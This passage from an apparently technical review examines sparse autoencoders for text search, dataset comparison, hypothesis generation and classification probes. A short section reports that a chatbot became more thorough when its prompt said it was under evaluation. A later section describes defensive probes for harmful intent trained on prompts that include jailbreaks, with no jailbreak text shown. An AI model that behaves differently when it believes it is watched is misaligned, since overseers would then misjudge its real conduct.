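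In medical search, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a mostly similar drop in scores. With 256 active latents, an SAE trained on Gemini embeddings scored below the original embeddings on five of six collections, for example 37.4 against 42.2 on NFCorpus. On the sixth, CURE, it scored higher, 59.9 against 52.8. *Xetrieval* (2026) tries to make such latents easier to interpret by training the SAE on more varied examples, adding embeddings of machine-written texts that describe each document from three perspectives.

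*Latent Terms* trains its SAEs on a search model's token vectors, before the model merges them into one vector for the document. It then ranks documents with BM25, treating the latents as words. This beat the model's own search method for both single-vector models tested. The gap was especially large on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to be hard for any method that represents a document as one vector. The best single-vector methods find under 10% of LIMIT's relevant documents in their top 20 results, while BM25 with ordinary words finds over 95%.

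The token vectors of a search model therefore contain useful information that its final embedding loses. Keeping such information could also explain some of the SAE's advantage in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Max-pooled token latents may detect a web address or an emoji because they keep small details, even if Llama represents style no better than an embedding model. Repeating the property searches with an SAE trained on an embedding model's token vectors would show how much of the advantage depends on Llama.

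### Embeddings designed for style

Some embedding models are designed to capture style, often by learning to place texts by the same author close together. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 models on tasks such as recognising authors, ordering texts by style and detecting AI-written text. Some of the tests include a distracting text that shares the topic but not the style. These are some of the English results, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

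| Model | Type | Overall | Finding texts by the same author | Ordering texts by style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | Style embedding | 50.8 | 77.6 | 19.8 |
| StyleDistance | Style embedding | 49.3 | 49.6 | 44.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Language model with no embedding training | 48.7 | 63.2 | 24.2 |
| E5-large-v2 | General embedding | 41.8 | 49.9 | 15.8 |
| Function-word counts | Simple counts | 36.5 | 43.1 | 14.5 |
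| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | General embedding | 34.7 | 35.2 | 23.1 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of Jiang and colleagues' baselines, did worse overall than counting words and phrases such as "the" and "instead of". Beating it on a question of style is therefore not a demanding test. Other general embeddings did better, so part of its poor result may be specific to Qwen or to how it was tested.

DeBERTa came close to the best style embeddings although it was never trained to compare texts, which supports the premise that language models represent style without being trained to. But DeBERTa, like BERT, reads in both directions, and left-to-right models like Llama scored about 37. Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens for DeBERTa but used only the last token's vector for the left-to-right models, so the gap could come from either the models or the averaging. SAE embeddings don't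 rely on the last token, which might help, but none of the 40 models tested was an SAE.

Like other dense embeddings, most style embeddings have no labelled dimensions, so a user can search for texts in the same style as an example but not for texts that contain hedging. LISA is an exception, since its dimensions are meant to be interpretable, but it scored only 40.3. An SAE embedding could therefore be useful for searching by description even if it scored below LUAR-CRUD on recognising authors.

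The closest available comparison is between SAE latents and traditional measurements of style. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built classifiers to tell AI-written text from human writing. One version used max-pooled latents from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, with SAEs trained on general text. Another used gram2vec, a set of more than 930 measurements that include punctuation, parts of speech, function words and emojis. Both were the same kind of simple classifier.

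On a held-out test set with many kinds of AI-written text, the latents reached an AUC of 0.94 and gram2vec 0.78, where chance is 0.5. On another large benchmark, the scores were 0.95 and 0.78. So the latents capture signs of AI writing that gram2vec, which counts grammatical and stylistic features such as punctuation, misses. Some of those signs may concern content, and the SAEs also gave the classifier far more features to choose from. When Dugan and colleagues narrowed the task to academic peer reviews written by people or by one of two known models, both methods were almost perfect, so the latents had an advantage only on more varied writing.

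## Describing datasets and finding unexpected patterns

Clustering and search start from a property that the user has named. Jiang and colleagues also used SAE embeddings to find properties that nobody had asked about. They counted which latents fired more often in one collection than in another, or fired together in the same documents unusually often, and read the labels of the highest-ranked ones. A wrong label does more harm here than in a search, because the label is what gets reported as the result.

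### Comparing collections

To compare two collections, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each where a given latent fires, then subtract one share from the other. With more than two collections, they take the target collection's share and subtract the highest share among the others, so a latent scores high only if it fires much more often in the target than in every other collection. For example, if a latent fires in 62% of one chatbot's answers and in 10%, 12% and 16% of the answers from three others, its score is 62 − 16 = 46 percentage points.

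When the two collections are answers to the same prompts, they cover roughly the same topics. The comparison then works like a large set of imperfect minimal pairs, and the top latents mostly concern how the models write.

The raw list of latents is noisy, so Jiang and colleagues take up to 200 with differences above three points, relabel them from new examples, and have a language model merge them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then reads every answer and decides which hypotheses fit it. The published percentages are based on the judge's decisions, so an unreliable latent can lead to a bad hypothesis but cannot inflate the result.

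They first tried the method, without the merging step, on known differences between film descriptions from different genres and between chatbot answers in 13 different tones. GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five latents with the true difference and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related answer and 0 for an unrelated one. The SAE averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. As a baseline, GPT-5 read both collections and described the main difference in a sentence. This scored 0.90 for genres, clearly better than the SAE, and 0.78 for tones, about the same. The scoring may have favored the SAE, because the judge was told to score a list by its closest item, and the SAE had five labels while the baseline had one sentence.

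Some of the SAE's partial scores are too low, though. For the "organized" tone, the judge gave 0.5 to one of the top latents, which detects transitions between questions and answers. The instruction for that tone was to answer as an FAQ, so the latent described the texts better than the word "organized" does.

### What sets one chatbot apart

The main test compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each against nine other recent models, on 1,000 chat prompts. In two baselines, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between the models' answers to each prompt. One baseline then summarised these lists and the other clustered them. The table groups similar hypotheses from the three methods and gives the judge's difference in percentage points.

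| Model | Property of its answers | SAE | Summarising baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Offers further help | +46.3 | +17.7 | +46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Uses tables | +38.1 | +7.7 | +34.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains corrupted characters | +35.4 | Not found | Not found |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Includes a "TL;DR" summary | Not found | +16.6 | +16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with "Of course!" or similar | +50.9 | Not found | +13.1 |
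| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Explains with extended analogies | Not found | +7.6 | Not found |

Grok-4's habit of offering more help is the most prominent finding, but a language model could find it too. The SAE was better at finding differences that were small in each answer and easy to overlook, such as a stock opening phrase or a few garbled characters. The garbled characters look like a text-encoding error, which may have happened when someone saved the answers rather than when the model wrote them. Such an error is still worth finding before anyone analyses the data further.

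Across these three comparisons, the SAE's hypotheses passed the judge's check more often than the baselines' did, and collectively covered more of each model's distinctive answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a language model loses specific differences because it has to compress many of them into a few phrases, whereas latent counts are easy to add up across documents.

The advantage mostly disappeared in comparisons of only two collections. The SAE's hypotheses then held up about as often as the baselines' and covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the answers. One of these tests compared LLaVA-Next, a model for text and images, with Vicuna-7B, the text model it is built on. The summarising baseline found that LLaVA-Next reasoned badly more often (+5.3 points) and made more factual errors (+2.3). The SAE found differences in sarcasm and odd interjections, but none in correctness.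 Perhaps Llama does not represent such errors, or the SAE has no suitably labelled latent for them.

In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told in its prompt that it was under evaluation. On coding problems, it then restated the problem's objective more often (+23.4 points) and gave more step-by-step analysis (+22.3). A line about deployment in production had a similar effect, increasing step-by-step breakdowns by 18.2 points, so these results don't show that the model responds to being tested in particular. Perhaps any such line makes the model more thorough, and a neutral one would have been a useful control.

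The smallest differences are unreliable. Jiang and colleagues count a hypothesis as valid if the judge finds a difference above one percentage point. If every answer in two collections of 1,000 were 5% likely to have some property, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one point. The judge also checks each hypothesis on the same answers that suggested it, so a difference that arose by chance can pass the check. This hardly matters for a difference of 46 points, but several published hypotheses have differences under two. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) addresses the general problem by pairing SAE-generated hypotheses with statistical methods for testing many at once.

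### Five generations of OpenAI models

Jiang and colleagues also looked for habits that became steadily more common from GPT-3.5-turbo through GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. They kept the latents whose frequency rose at every step, ranked them by total rise and relabelled the top 50. If the five frequencies were in random order, about 1 latent in 120, or roughly 550 in the dictionary, would rise at every step. The ranking and the judge's check therefore matter more than the steady rise.

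The judge confirmed that newer models give more nuanced explanations with trade-offs, use more list-like layouts and write more hyphenated technical phrases. From GPT-4.1 onwards, they also offer follow-up help tailored to the user's question. All four trends concern how the models respond rather than what they discuss, which fits the idea that latents capture more than topic. Using identical prompts makes such trends easier to see, but latents that tracked only topic could not have revealed them.

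To find changes tied to particular kinds of request, the researchers looked for pairs of latents, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that increasingly occurred together. They found about 70 and picked one linking role-play with poetic descriptions of nature, largely because it interested them. After relabelling the second latent, they suspected that newer models describe objects as if they were alive. They had GPT-4o write 185 role-play prompts, and the judge found personified objects in a larger share of the answers with each model generation, and in almost all of GPT-5's. Because every prompt was a role-play, the test cannot show whether newer models also personify objects more in ordinary answers.

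### Finding properties that occur together

The same counts can reveal correlations within one collection. Jiang and colleagues score each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Here *P*(*i*) is the share of documents in which latent *i* fires, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share in which latents *i* and *j* both fire. The score is 1 if the two always fire together, 0 if they fire together as often as they would by chance, and −1 if they never fire together.

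Suppose that in 1,000 documents a latent for Croatian fires in 12, a latent for emojis fires in 20, and both fire in 10. If they fired independently, we would expect both to fire in 0.012 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 0.24 documents. Ten is about 42 times as many, so the score is log 41.7 ÷ (−log 0.01) = 3.73 ÷ 4.61, or 0.81. For two common latents that each fire in 500 documents and both fire in 300, the score is only 0.15, although they fire together in thirty times as many documents.

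This focus on rare pairs suits a search for oddities, but it also gives high scores to coincidences. Two latents that each fire in only one document get the maximum score of 1 if it happens to be the same document. The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion pairs, so there are many chances for such coincidences, and the search needs a minimum frequency.

Most high-scoring pairs are also obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar dense embeddings. They also drop latents labelled as generic grammar or formatting, and pairs whose latents fire on the same or neighbouring tokens, which usually means both latents detect the same thing. The grammar filter makes the list easier to read, but it removes some of the properties that distinguish SAEs from topic models.

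To test the method, the researchers hid ten machine-written texts among 990 documents from the Pile. They used three such sets, one at a time: Croatian texts full of emojis, explanations of baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE recovered pairs of latents that matched each hidden pattern. A language model that read all 1,000 texts only sometimes found the patterns, and its answer changed when the researchers shuffled the documents.

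The language model read a larger collection of 10,000 texts in ten batches of 1,000. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each pattern, depending on how common the hidden texts were.

| Hidden pattern | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
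| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 0.5% or above, a person who read all the batches' suggestions would have seen every pattern at least once. At 0.2%, the language model missed nearly all of them. However, the SAE's test was easier in one respect, because the researchers identified its successes by searching the labels for words such as "slang" and "baseball". Someone who didn't know what was hidden would have to notice the right pair in a longer list.

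On real data, the researchers had a judge check whether the properties in each pair occurred together. The SAE's pairs passed this check more often than those from a language model or a topic model. In 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, latents for question-and-answer text occurred with latents for software, and latents for biographies occurred with latents for category lists. The first pair reflects the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the second reflects Wikipedia. Both were already known to be sources of the Pile, so the pairs are good evidence that the method works but reveal little new about the dataset.

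### "I hope it is correct"

The most convincing example concerns the training data for Tulu-3, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama-3.1-8B. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers and searched for latents in the prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in the answers. Latents for maths, lists and LaTeX, a notation for formulas, often occurred with a latent for "hope". When they read the examples, they found that many answers to maths problems ended with "I hope it is correct", which explained the unexpected connection. The developers had included that wording in their formatting instructions to the model that wrote the answers.

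A phrase in the training data does harm only if the model learns it, so Jiang and colleagues next investigated when Tulu-3 would use it. They compared maths problems whose answers contained the phrase with those whose answers did not, and identified five features of a prompt that might trigger it. They then wrote new prompts that varied these features and gave them to Tulu-3.

The model had learned the phrase. It used it most reliably in response to prompts with several parts and a character, such as a named person with a problem to solve, even in some coding problems. It used the phrase less when prompts had one part and no character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, never used the phrase.

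The latents suggested where to look, but the evidence came from the experiment on the finished model, so the result does not depend on the accuracy of any label. A language model that read the same data in batches missed the connection. Counting repeated phrases in the answers takes much less computation and would probably have found "I hope it is correct", since the wording hardly varies. It would not have linked the phrase to problems with several parts and a character, because such problems have few words in common.

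### How much cheaper?

Jiang and colleagues report that comparing datasets with SAEs costs one-eighth to one-half as much as using language models. They base this on token counts, adding Llama and Gemini tokens together as if both cost the same. The next table compares the SAE with the summarising baseline, which used only Gemini, and shows how the saving would change if a Llama token cost half or twice as much as a Gemini token.

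| Comparison | SAE tokens (Llama + Gemini) | Baseline tokens | Saving at equal prices | If Llama costs half | If Llama costs twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | 2.4M + 1.1M | 25.3M | 7.2× | 11.0× | 4.3× |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.34M + 0.36M | 1.7M | 2.4× | 3.2× | 1.6× |
| Evaluation and deployment prompts | 6.3M + 1.1M | 15.4M | 2.1× | 3.6× | 1.1× |

Token counts can be a poor guide to cost when models are priced differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write labels and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini to check them. Leaving out the check cut the number of tokens by about 99%, from 7.4 million to about 0.1 million, but cut the cost by only about 88%, from $1.29 to $0.15, because the remaining tokens were charged at GPT-4o's higher price.

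The count also leaves out the tokens a judge would use to check the hypotheses. In the comparisons of several models, Llama used about 2.4 million tokens to read the answers once. A judge that reads them again for each of ten hypotheses would use around 24 million, whichever method produced the hypotheses. Including these tokens would reduce the sevenfold saving in tokens to less than twofold, though a user could use fewer by checking only a sample of the answers.

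Language models are also getting cheaper. If the cost of a given level of performance fell tenfold a year, for example, an eightfold saving would equal about eleven months of price declines. Cheaper models help the SAE method too, since it uses them for labels and summaries, but its reader model is harder to replace because the Goodfire dictionary works only with Llama 3.3 70B. Someone who uses a language model directly can switch to a cheaper one as soon as it is released.

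The more lasting advantage is that once Llama has processed a collection, the SAE latents can be reused for any number of comparisons, whereas the baselines must process the answers again each time. An SAE is therefore more useful to a team that keeps adding new models to the same comparison than to someone with a single question about two datasets.

### When the labels are wrong

Jiang and colleagues measured label accuracy on three collections of 1,000 texts: documents from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's answers to chat prompts. They sampled 100 latents, had a judge decide which texts matched each label, and compared its decisions with the texts on which the latent fired. With Goodfire's original labels, the distribution of F1 scores was similar across the three collections, so labels written from chat data seem to be about as accurate on other kinds of text. An SAE for the smaller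 Llama-3.1-8B showed more variation.

With new labels, the larger model was clearly better only on GPT-5's answers, which most resemble the SAE's training data. On the other two collections, the 70B model's latents were no more accurate than the 8B model's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that better labels will require better SAEs, not just a bigger reader model. They tested only latents that fire in more than 10% of documents. Rarer latents, which matter most when searching for unexpected patterns, could be less accurate because the labelling model has fewer examples to work from.

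Duplicate labels cause a different problem, because they can split a large difference among many latents. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports 537 latents for offensive requests. In the extreme case, if offensive requests were 20 points more common in one collection and each latent detected a separate, equal share of them, each would show a difference of less than 0.04 points. Real latents overlap, so their differences would be larger, but the three-point cutoff could still remove many of them.

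Another latent has a label about black holes but fires on the word "black". If it fires in a collection of comments about race, a reader could wrongly conclude that the commenters are interested in astronomy. The dissimilarity filter makes such mistakes more likely to appear in the results, because a wrong label often makes an ordinary pair look surprising. For example, the pair "black holes" and "racial discrimination" would rank as an interesting discovery, and someone would have to read the comments to notice the mistake.

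A smaller dictionary can lack the necessary latent. Jiang and colleagues repeated their main tests on Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Both recovered some of the known differences in film genre and tone, but clearly fewer than the Llama SAE. The larger Gemma dictionary revealed some of the hidden correlations, along with a lot of noise. The smaller one revealed none, and none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

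The property-search experiments also included SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. With 16,000 latents, the SAEs for the 9B and 2B models performed about equally well, while wider SAEs improved the results, so width mattered more than model size. Width cannot explain the whole gap with Llama, because the 65,000-latent Gemma SAE is about as wide as Goodfire's. The Gemma models were also smaller, came from another family and were not trained as chatbots, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

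### Hypotheses about an outcome

Movva and colleagues use SAEs to find properties of texts that predict a known outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, first trains a small SAE, with around a thousand latents, on dense embeddings of the texts. A regression with an L1 penalty then picks the latents that best predict the outcome. Finally, GPT-4o writes a label for each of these latents, and each label is a hypothesis about which property predicts the outcome.

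The researchers prove a bound on how much predictive power can disappear between a latent and its label. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with a property and texts without it. Then

$$S_{\text{label}} \ge S_{\text{latent}} - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\text{label absent}),\, P(\text{latent off})\big)}$$

Precision and recall measure how well the label and the latent agree. Suppose headlines that activate a latent win 60% of their contests and other headlines win 40%, so the latent's *S* is 0.20. If the latent and its label each apply to 10% of headlines, and precision and recall are both 0.9, replacing the latent with the label lowers *S* by at most 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11, so the label's *S* is at least 0.09. With precision and recall of 0.8, *S* could fall by as much as 0.22, so a positive *S* is no longer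 guaranteed. The label may still predict the outcome well, but researchers would need to test it to find out.

Movva and colleagues tested their labels on texts they had not used in the earlier steps. For each of three datasets, they generated 20 hypotheses per method and counted how many remained significant in a joint regression, after correcting for testing 20 at once. The methods included BERTopic, which groups texts into topics; NLParam, which labels the units of a network trained to predict the outcome; and HypoGeniC, which has a language model propose hypotheses from examples.

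| Outcome to predict | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two headlines got more clicks | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Party of a speaker in the US Congress | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The headlines are the most useful test of whether latents capture more than topic. Both headlines in each pair introduced the same article on the website Upworthy, which showed visitors one or the other at random. Topic therefore explains little of the difference in clicks, and the topic model found only one significant hypothesis. The SAE's hypotheses included that expressions of surprise increase clicks and that questions addressed to the reader reduce them. Some of the others concerned subject matter, such as politics or the environment, since two headlines for one article can emphasise different parts of it.

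These latents came from OpenAI's dense embeddings, so the embeddings must contain information about surprise and direct questions. Dense embeddings can therefore encode the form of a text, even though the latents from the search model SimLM were mostly about subject matter and grouping texts by overall similarity tends to bring out their topics.

The comparison was slightly uneven because two of the baselines were limited to 20,000 training examples from the larger datasets to keep costs down, while HypotheSAEs could use over 100,000. This does not explain the result for headlines, where the gap was widest even though every method had the whole training set. On the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 to run, compared with $11.02 for HypoGeniC, $69.92 for NLParam and $0.19 for BERTopic.

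Movva and colleagues also compared their hypotheses with 300 phrases that economists had linked to one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from the SAE raised it to 0.74. The hypotheses were easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" marks Democratic speakers, and the corresponding hypothesis describes these speakers as criticising oil companies.

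A pattern may hold in one part of a dataset and reverse in another. For instance, criticism of public spending might be more common among Democrats in debates on defence and among Republicans in debates on welfare, and so appear unrelated to party overall. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to such cases by accounting for a factor like policy area when selecting latents. The SAE can stay the same because only the regression uses the outcome.

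### Where one language model predicts better than another

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, asked which kinds of text one language model predicts better than another. They represented each word in about 80 million words of text by 768 numbers from an embedding of the word in its context, plus the probabilities that the two models gave it. Two numbers out of 770 would have little influence, so they scaled up the two probabilities to make up 70% of each vector's total size, then trained an SAE on the vectors. A latent can therefore stand for something like "exclamation marks after emotional statements, where model A does better".

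Average scores hid many of the differences found between models. Llama 2 7B's chat version predicted ordinary text much worse than the base model, with a perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9 (lower is better), but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, including many in dialogue and narrative. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost equal perplexity but differed on more features than any other pair. Larger models were better at archaic spellings and dialect.

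Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether these differences also appear in what the models write. They made eight predictions, for example that Llama would produce more tabs and OLMo more commas. Six of the predicted differences were significant at the 5% level, and three (tabs, "https" and commas) would remain significant after correcting for the eight tests. They chose features tied to specific strings because these are easy to count, so the test does not cover the more abstract features, such as those for conversational phrases.

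### Are autoencoders better at discovery?

Peng and colleagues, who also developed HypotheSAEs, later wrote a position paper on when SAEs are useful, subtitled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. It distinguishes tasks in which the user supplies a concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model less sycophantic, from tasks in which the method must find one, such as learning what makes a headline popular. An "unknown" can be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that the researcher did not know predicted clicks.

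They argue that published results fit this distinction. SAEs have performed worse than simple methods in large tests of detecting and steering known concepts, but have done well at generating hypotheses. SAEs have also helped to explain how models work. When Anthropic researchers studied a model writing a rhyming couplet, they found that a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, which suggested that it planned the rhyme.

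SAEs can be more useful for finding unexpected patterns than for detecting known concepts. A classifier for a known concept can use the raw activations, which contain all the information in the latents and more, but raw activations don't come with a list of candidate concepts. Errors also matter less when looking for hypotheses. A latent that misses half the texts about dogs is a poor dog detector, but it can still lead a researcher to consider "dogs" as a hypothesis and then check every text for dogs without using the SAE again.

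Checking catches false hypotheses, but it cannot recover a hypothesis that the SAE never suggested. The small Gemma dictionary had no latent for Croatian, so no amount of checking would have revealed the link between Croatian and emojis. An SAE can also miss a difference when the relevant latent is absorbed or when the difference is spread over hundreds of duplicate latents. If an SAE finds no differences between two collections, that is therefore weak evidence that they are alike.

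The results don't fully fit the argument that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. Describing the difference between two film genres is a discovery task, and GPT-5 did it better than the SAE. A language model also found Grok-4's offers of help and matched the SAE when there were only two collections to compare. Searching for a named property involves a known concept, yet the SAE was slightly ahead of the best dense method on average. Peng and colleagues allow for such exceptions and don't rule out that SAEs will prove useful for known concepts too.

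*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one of the papers with negative results, poses a more direct challenge. It describes a latent that separated human from AI-written text in one dataset by firing mainly on full stops and other punctuation, a quirk that might not hold in other datasets. This is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind, but the paper reports that simple methods without an SAE could find such flaws about as well.

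How much counting a task requires may explain the results better than whether the concept is known. The SAE's clearest successes were patterns visible only across many documents: a stock opening phrase among ten chatbots, a link present in 0.2% of texts, and a turn of phrase that slightly raises the odds of a click. Language models did as well or better when the difference was obvious from a sample or took judgement to see, as with flawed reasoning.

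If so, the advantage depends on how much text a language model can compare reliably, which has changed since these tests. Movva and colleagues wrote that language models could not work from many examples at once because their context and reasoning were limited, and their baselines used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Jiang and colleagues mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Much stronger models are now available, and a fair test today would let one of them write and run its own counting code on the same collections.

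## Classifying text with latent activations

Someone with labelled examples of a property can train a classifier directly on the reader model's activations, without an SAE. Since early 2025, researchers have repeatedly compared such classifiers with ones built on SAE latents. Those built on latents have mostly performed slightly worse, though they are easier to inspect.

### Sparse probes

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that sees only a few latents. To build one that detects angry emails, a researcher passes labelled emails through the reader model and its SAE, works out each latent's average strength on the angry emails and on the others, and keeps the *k* latents for which the two averages differ most. Logistic regression then gives each of these latents a weight:

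$$P(\text{angry}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly a latent activates, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. A dense probe uses the same formula with the raw activation in place of the latents. In Gemma 2 9B, a dense probe therefore has 3,584 weights instead of, for example, 16.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that this way of choosing latents favours those with large activations. A latent that averages 6.0 on angry emails and 5.0 on the rest would be chosen over one that averages 0.5 on angry emails and never fires on the rest, although the second is a better sign of anger.

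Latents cannot hold more information than the activation they come from, so with unlimited examples and no restriction on the type of classifier, the raw activation would always do at least as well. Latents can still help when examples are few or some labels are wrong. With 3,584 weights and 1,000 examples, a dense probe can almost always fit every training label, including the wrong ones. A probe with 16 weights is much less flexible, so if the right latents exist, it should fit fewer coincidences and errors. Latents may also let a person read what the classifier relies on, because each weight belongs to a latent with a description.

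### 113 tasks under difficult conditions

Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs help classify text when data is limited or noisy in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence implies another. Many of these tasks require more than identifying the topic. The main tests used the activation on the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs had about 16,000 to 1 million latents, and each probe used 16 or 128 of them.

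Trying enough SAE settings will turn up one that beats the baseline on the test set by chance. To avoid this, the researchers imagined a practitioner with five standard methods: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and only then sees its AUC on the test data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices and checked whether the test AUC improved.

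| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain at any level |
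| Changed distribution | Test texts translated or altered, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

Validation data would be misleading under label noise or changed distributions, so for those conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the standard condition, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. With scarce data or imbalanced classes, the practitioner picked one on up to 40 tasks, but average performance still did not improve.

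A latent can respond to a narrower range of text than its label suggests. To detect the phrase "living room", the probe relied on a latent labelled as mentions of living rooms. On its own, this latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Brinkmann and colleagues, by contrast, found grammatical latents that respond across languages. Removing latents that a language model rated as irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, recovering only a small part of the loss.

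### Pooling changes the comparison

These results are a poor test of SAE embeddings because the probes used only the last token, while SAE embeddings use the whole document. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also trained probes on each latent's maximum over all tokens for 60 of the tasks. The share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

But the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a dense probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. Much of the latents' apparent benefit had come from using more of the text. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, Kantamneni and Engels describe a pattern in which they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and the gains disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

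Other researchers have reported that SAE classifiers clearly outperform baselines. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that one such result, by Gallifant and colleagues, came from a comparison with last-token baselines. They are cautious about how much the choice of baseline explains, since the two studies also differed in their data, models and ways of choosing latents. A fair test would match all of these.

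A probe on the latents may be good enough for someone who has already computed SAE embeddings, but there is little reason to obtain an SAE just to build a classifier.

### Harmful intent is more than a harmful topic

*Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team of a single property, whether a user intends harm.

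The task separates intent from topic. Some harmless prompts quoted a dangerous request but asked only how many words it contained. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

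The researchers expected sparse probes to do better on the new prompts. If a few latents stood for danger, violence and similar concepts, a probe limited to those latents would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Instead, the dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the new prompts. Single latents could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

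The model's activations therefore encode the difference between asking for something dangerous and asking how long a dangerous request is. This supports the premise that activations encode more than topic, but casts doubt on whether a handful of latents can represent that difference. The reconstructions also lost some of the information. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower than one on the originals for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for new ones. The latents may retain some of what this probe missed, since a probe trained directly on them could weight them more freely.

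Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the right concepts or whether harmful intent does not break down into a few basic concepts. They called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to change direction. These results and similar findings by others led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

### Later tests and better encoders

Artificial data can remove that ambiguity, because researchers choose which features it contains. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), dense probes identified the 4,096 most common planted features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Each planted feature had its own direction, so at least part of the gap comes from the SAEs. However, the dense probes were trained on plenty of correct labels, which practitioners often lack.

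The encoder may be partly why SAE latents don't beat raw activations at classifying text. It computes the latents in one step, but a slower method can search for the best sparse combination of directions for each text. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested such a method on eight text-classification tasks. The method scored 92.38 on average, against 92.21 for probes on raw activations, while ordinary SAE latents never beat the raw activations. The gain of 0.17 is about the size of the uncertainty in the raw-activation score (±0.16), so the slower method is better described as matching probes on raw activations than as beating them.

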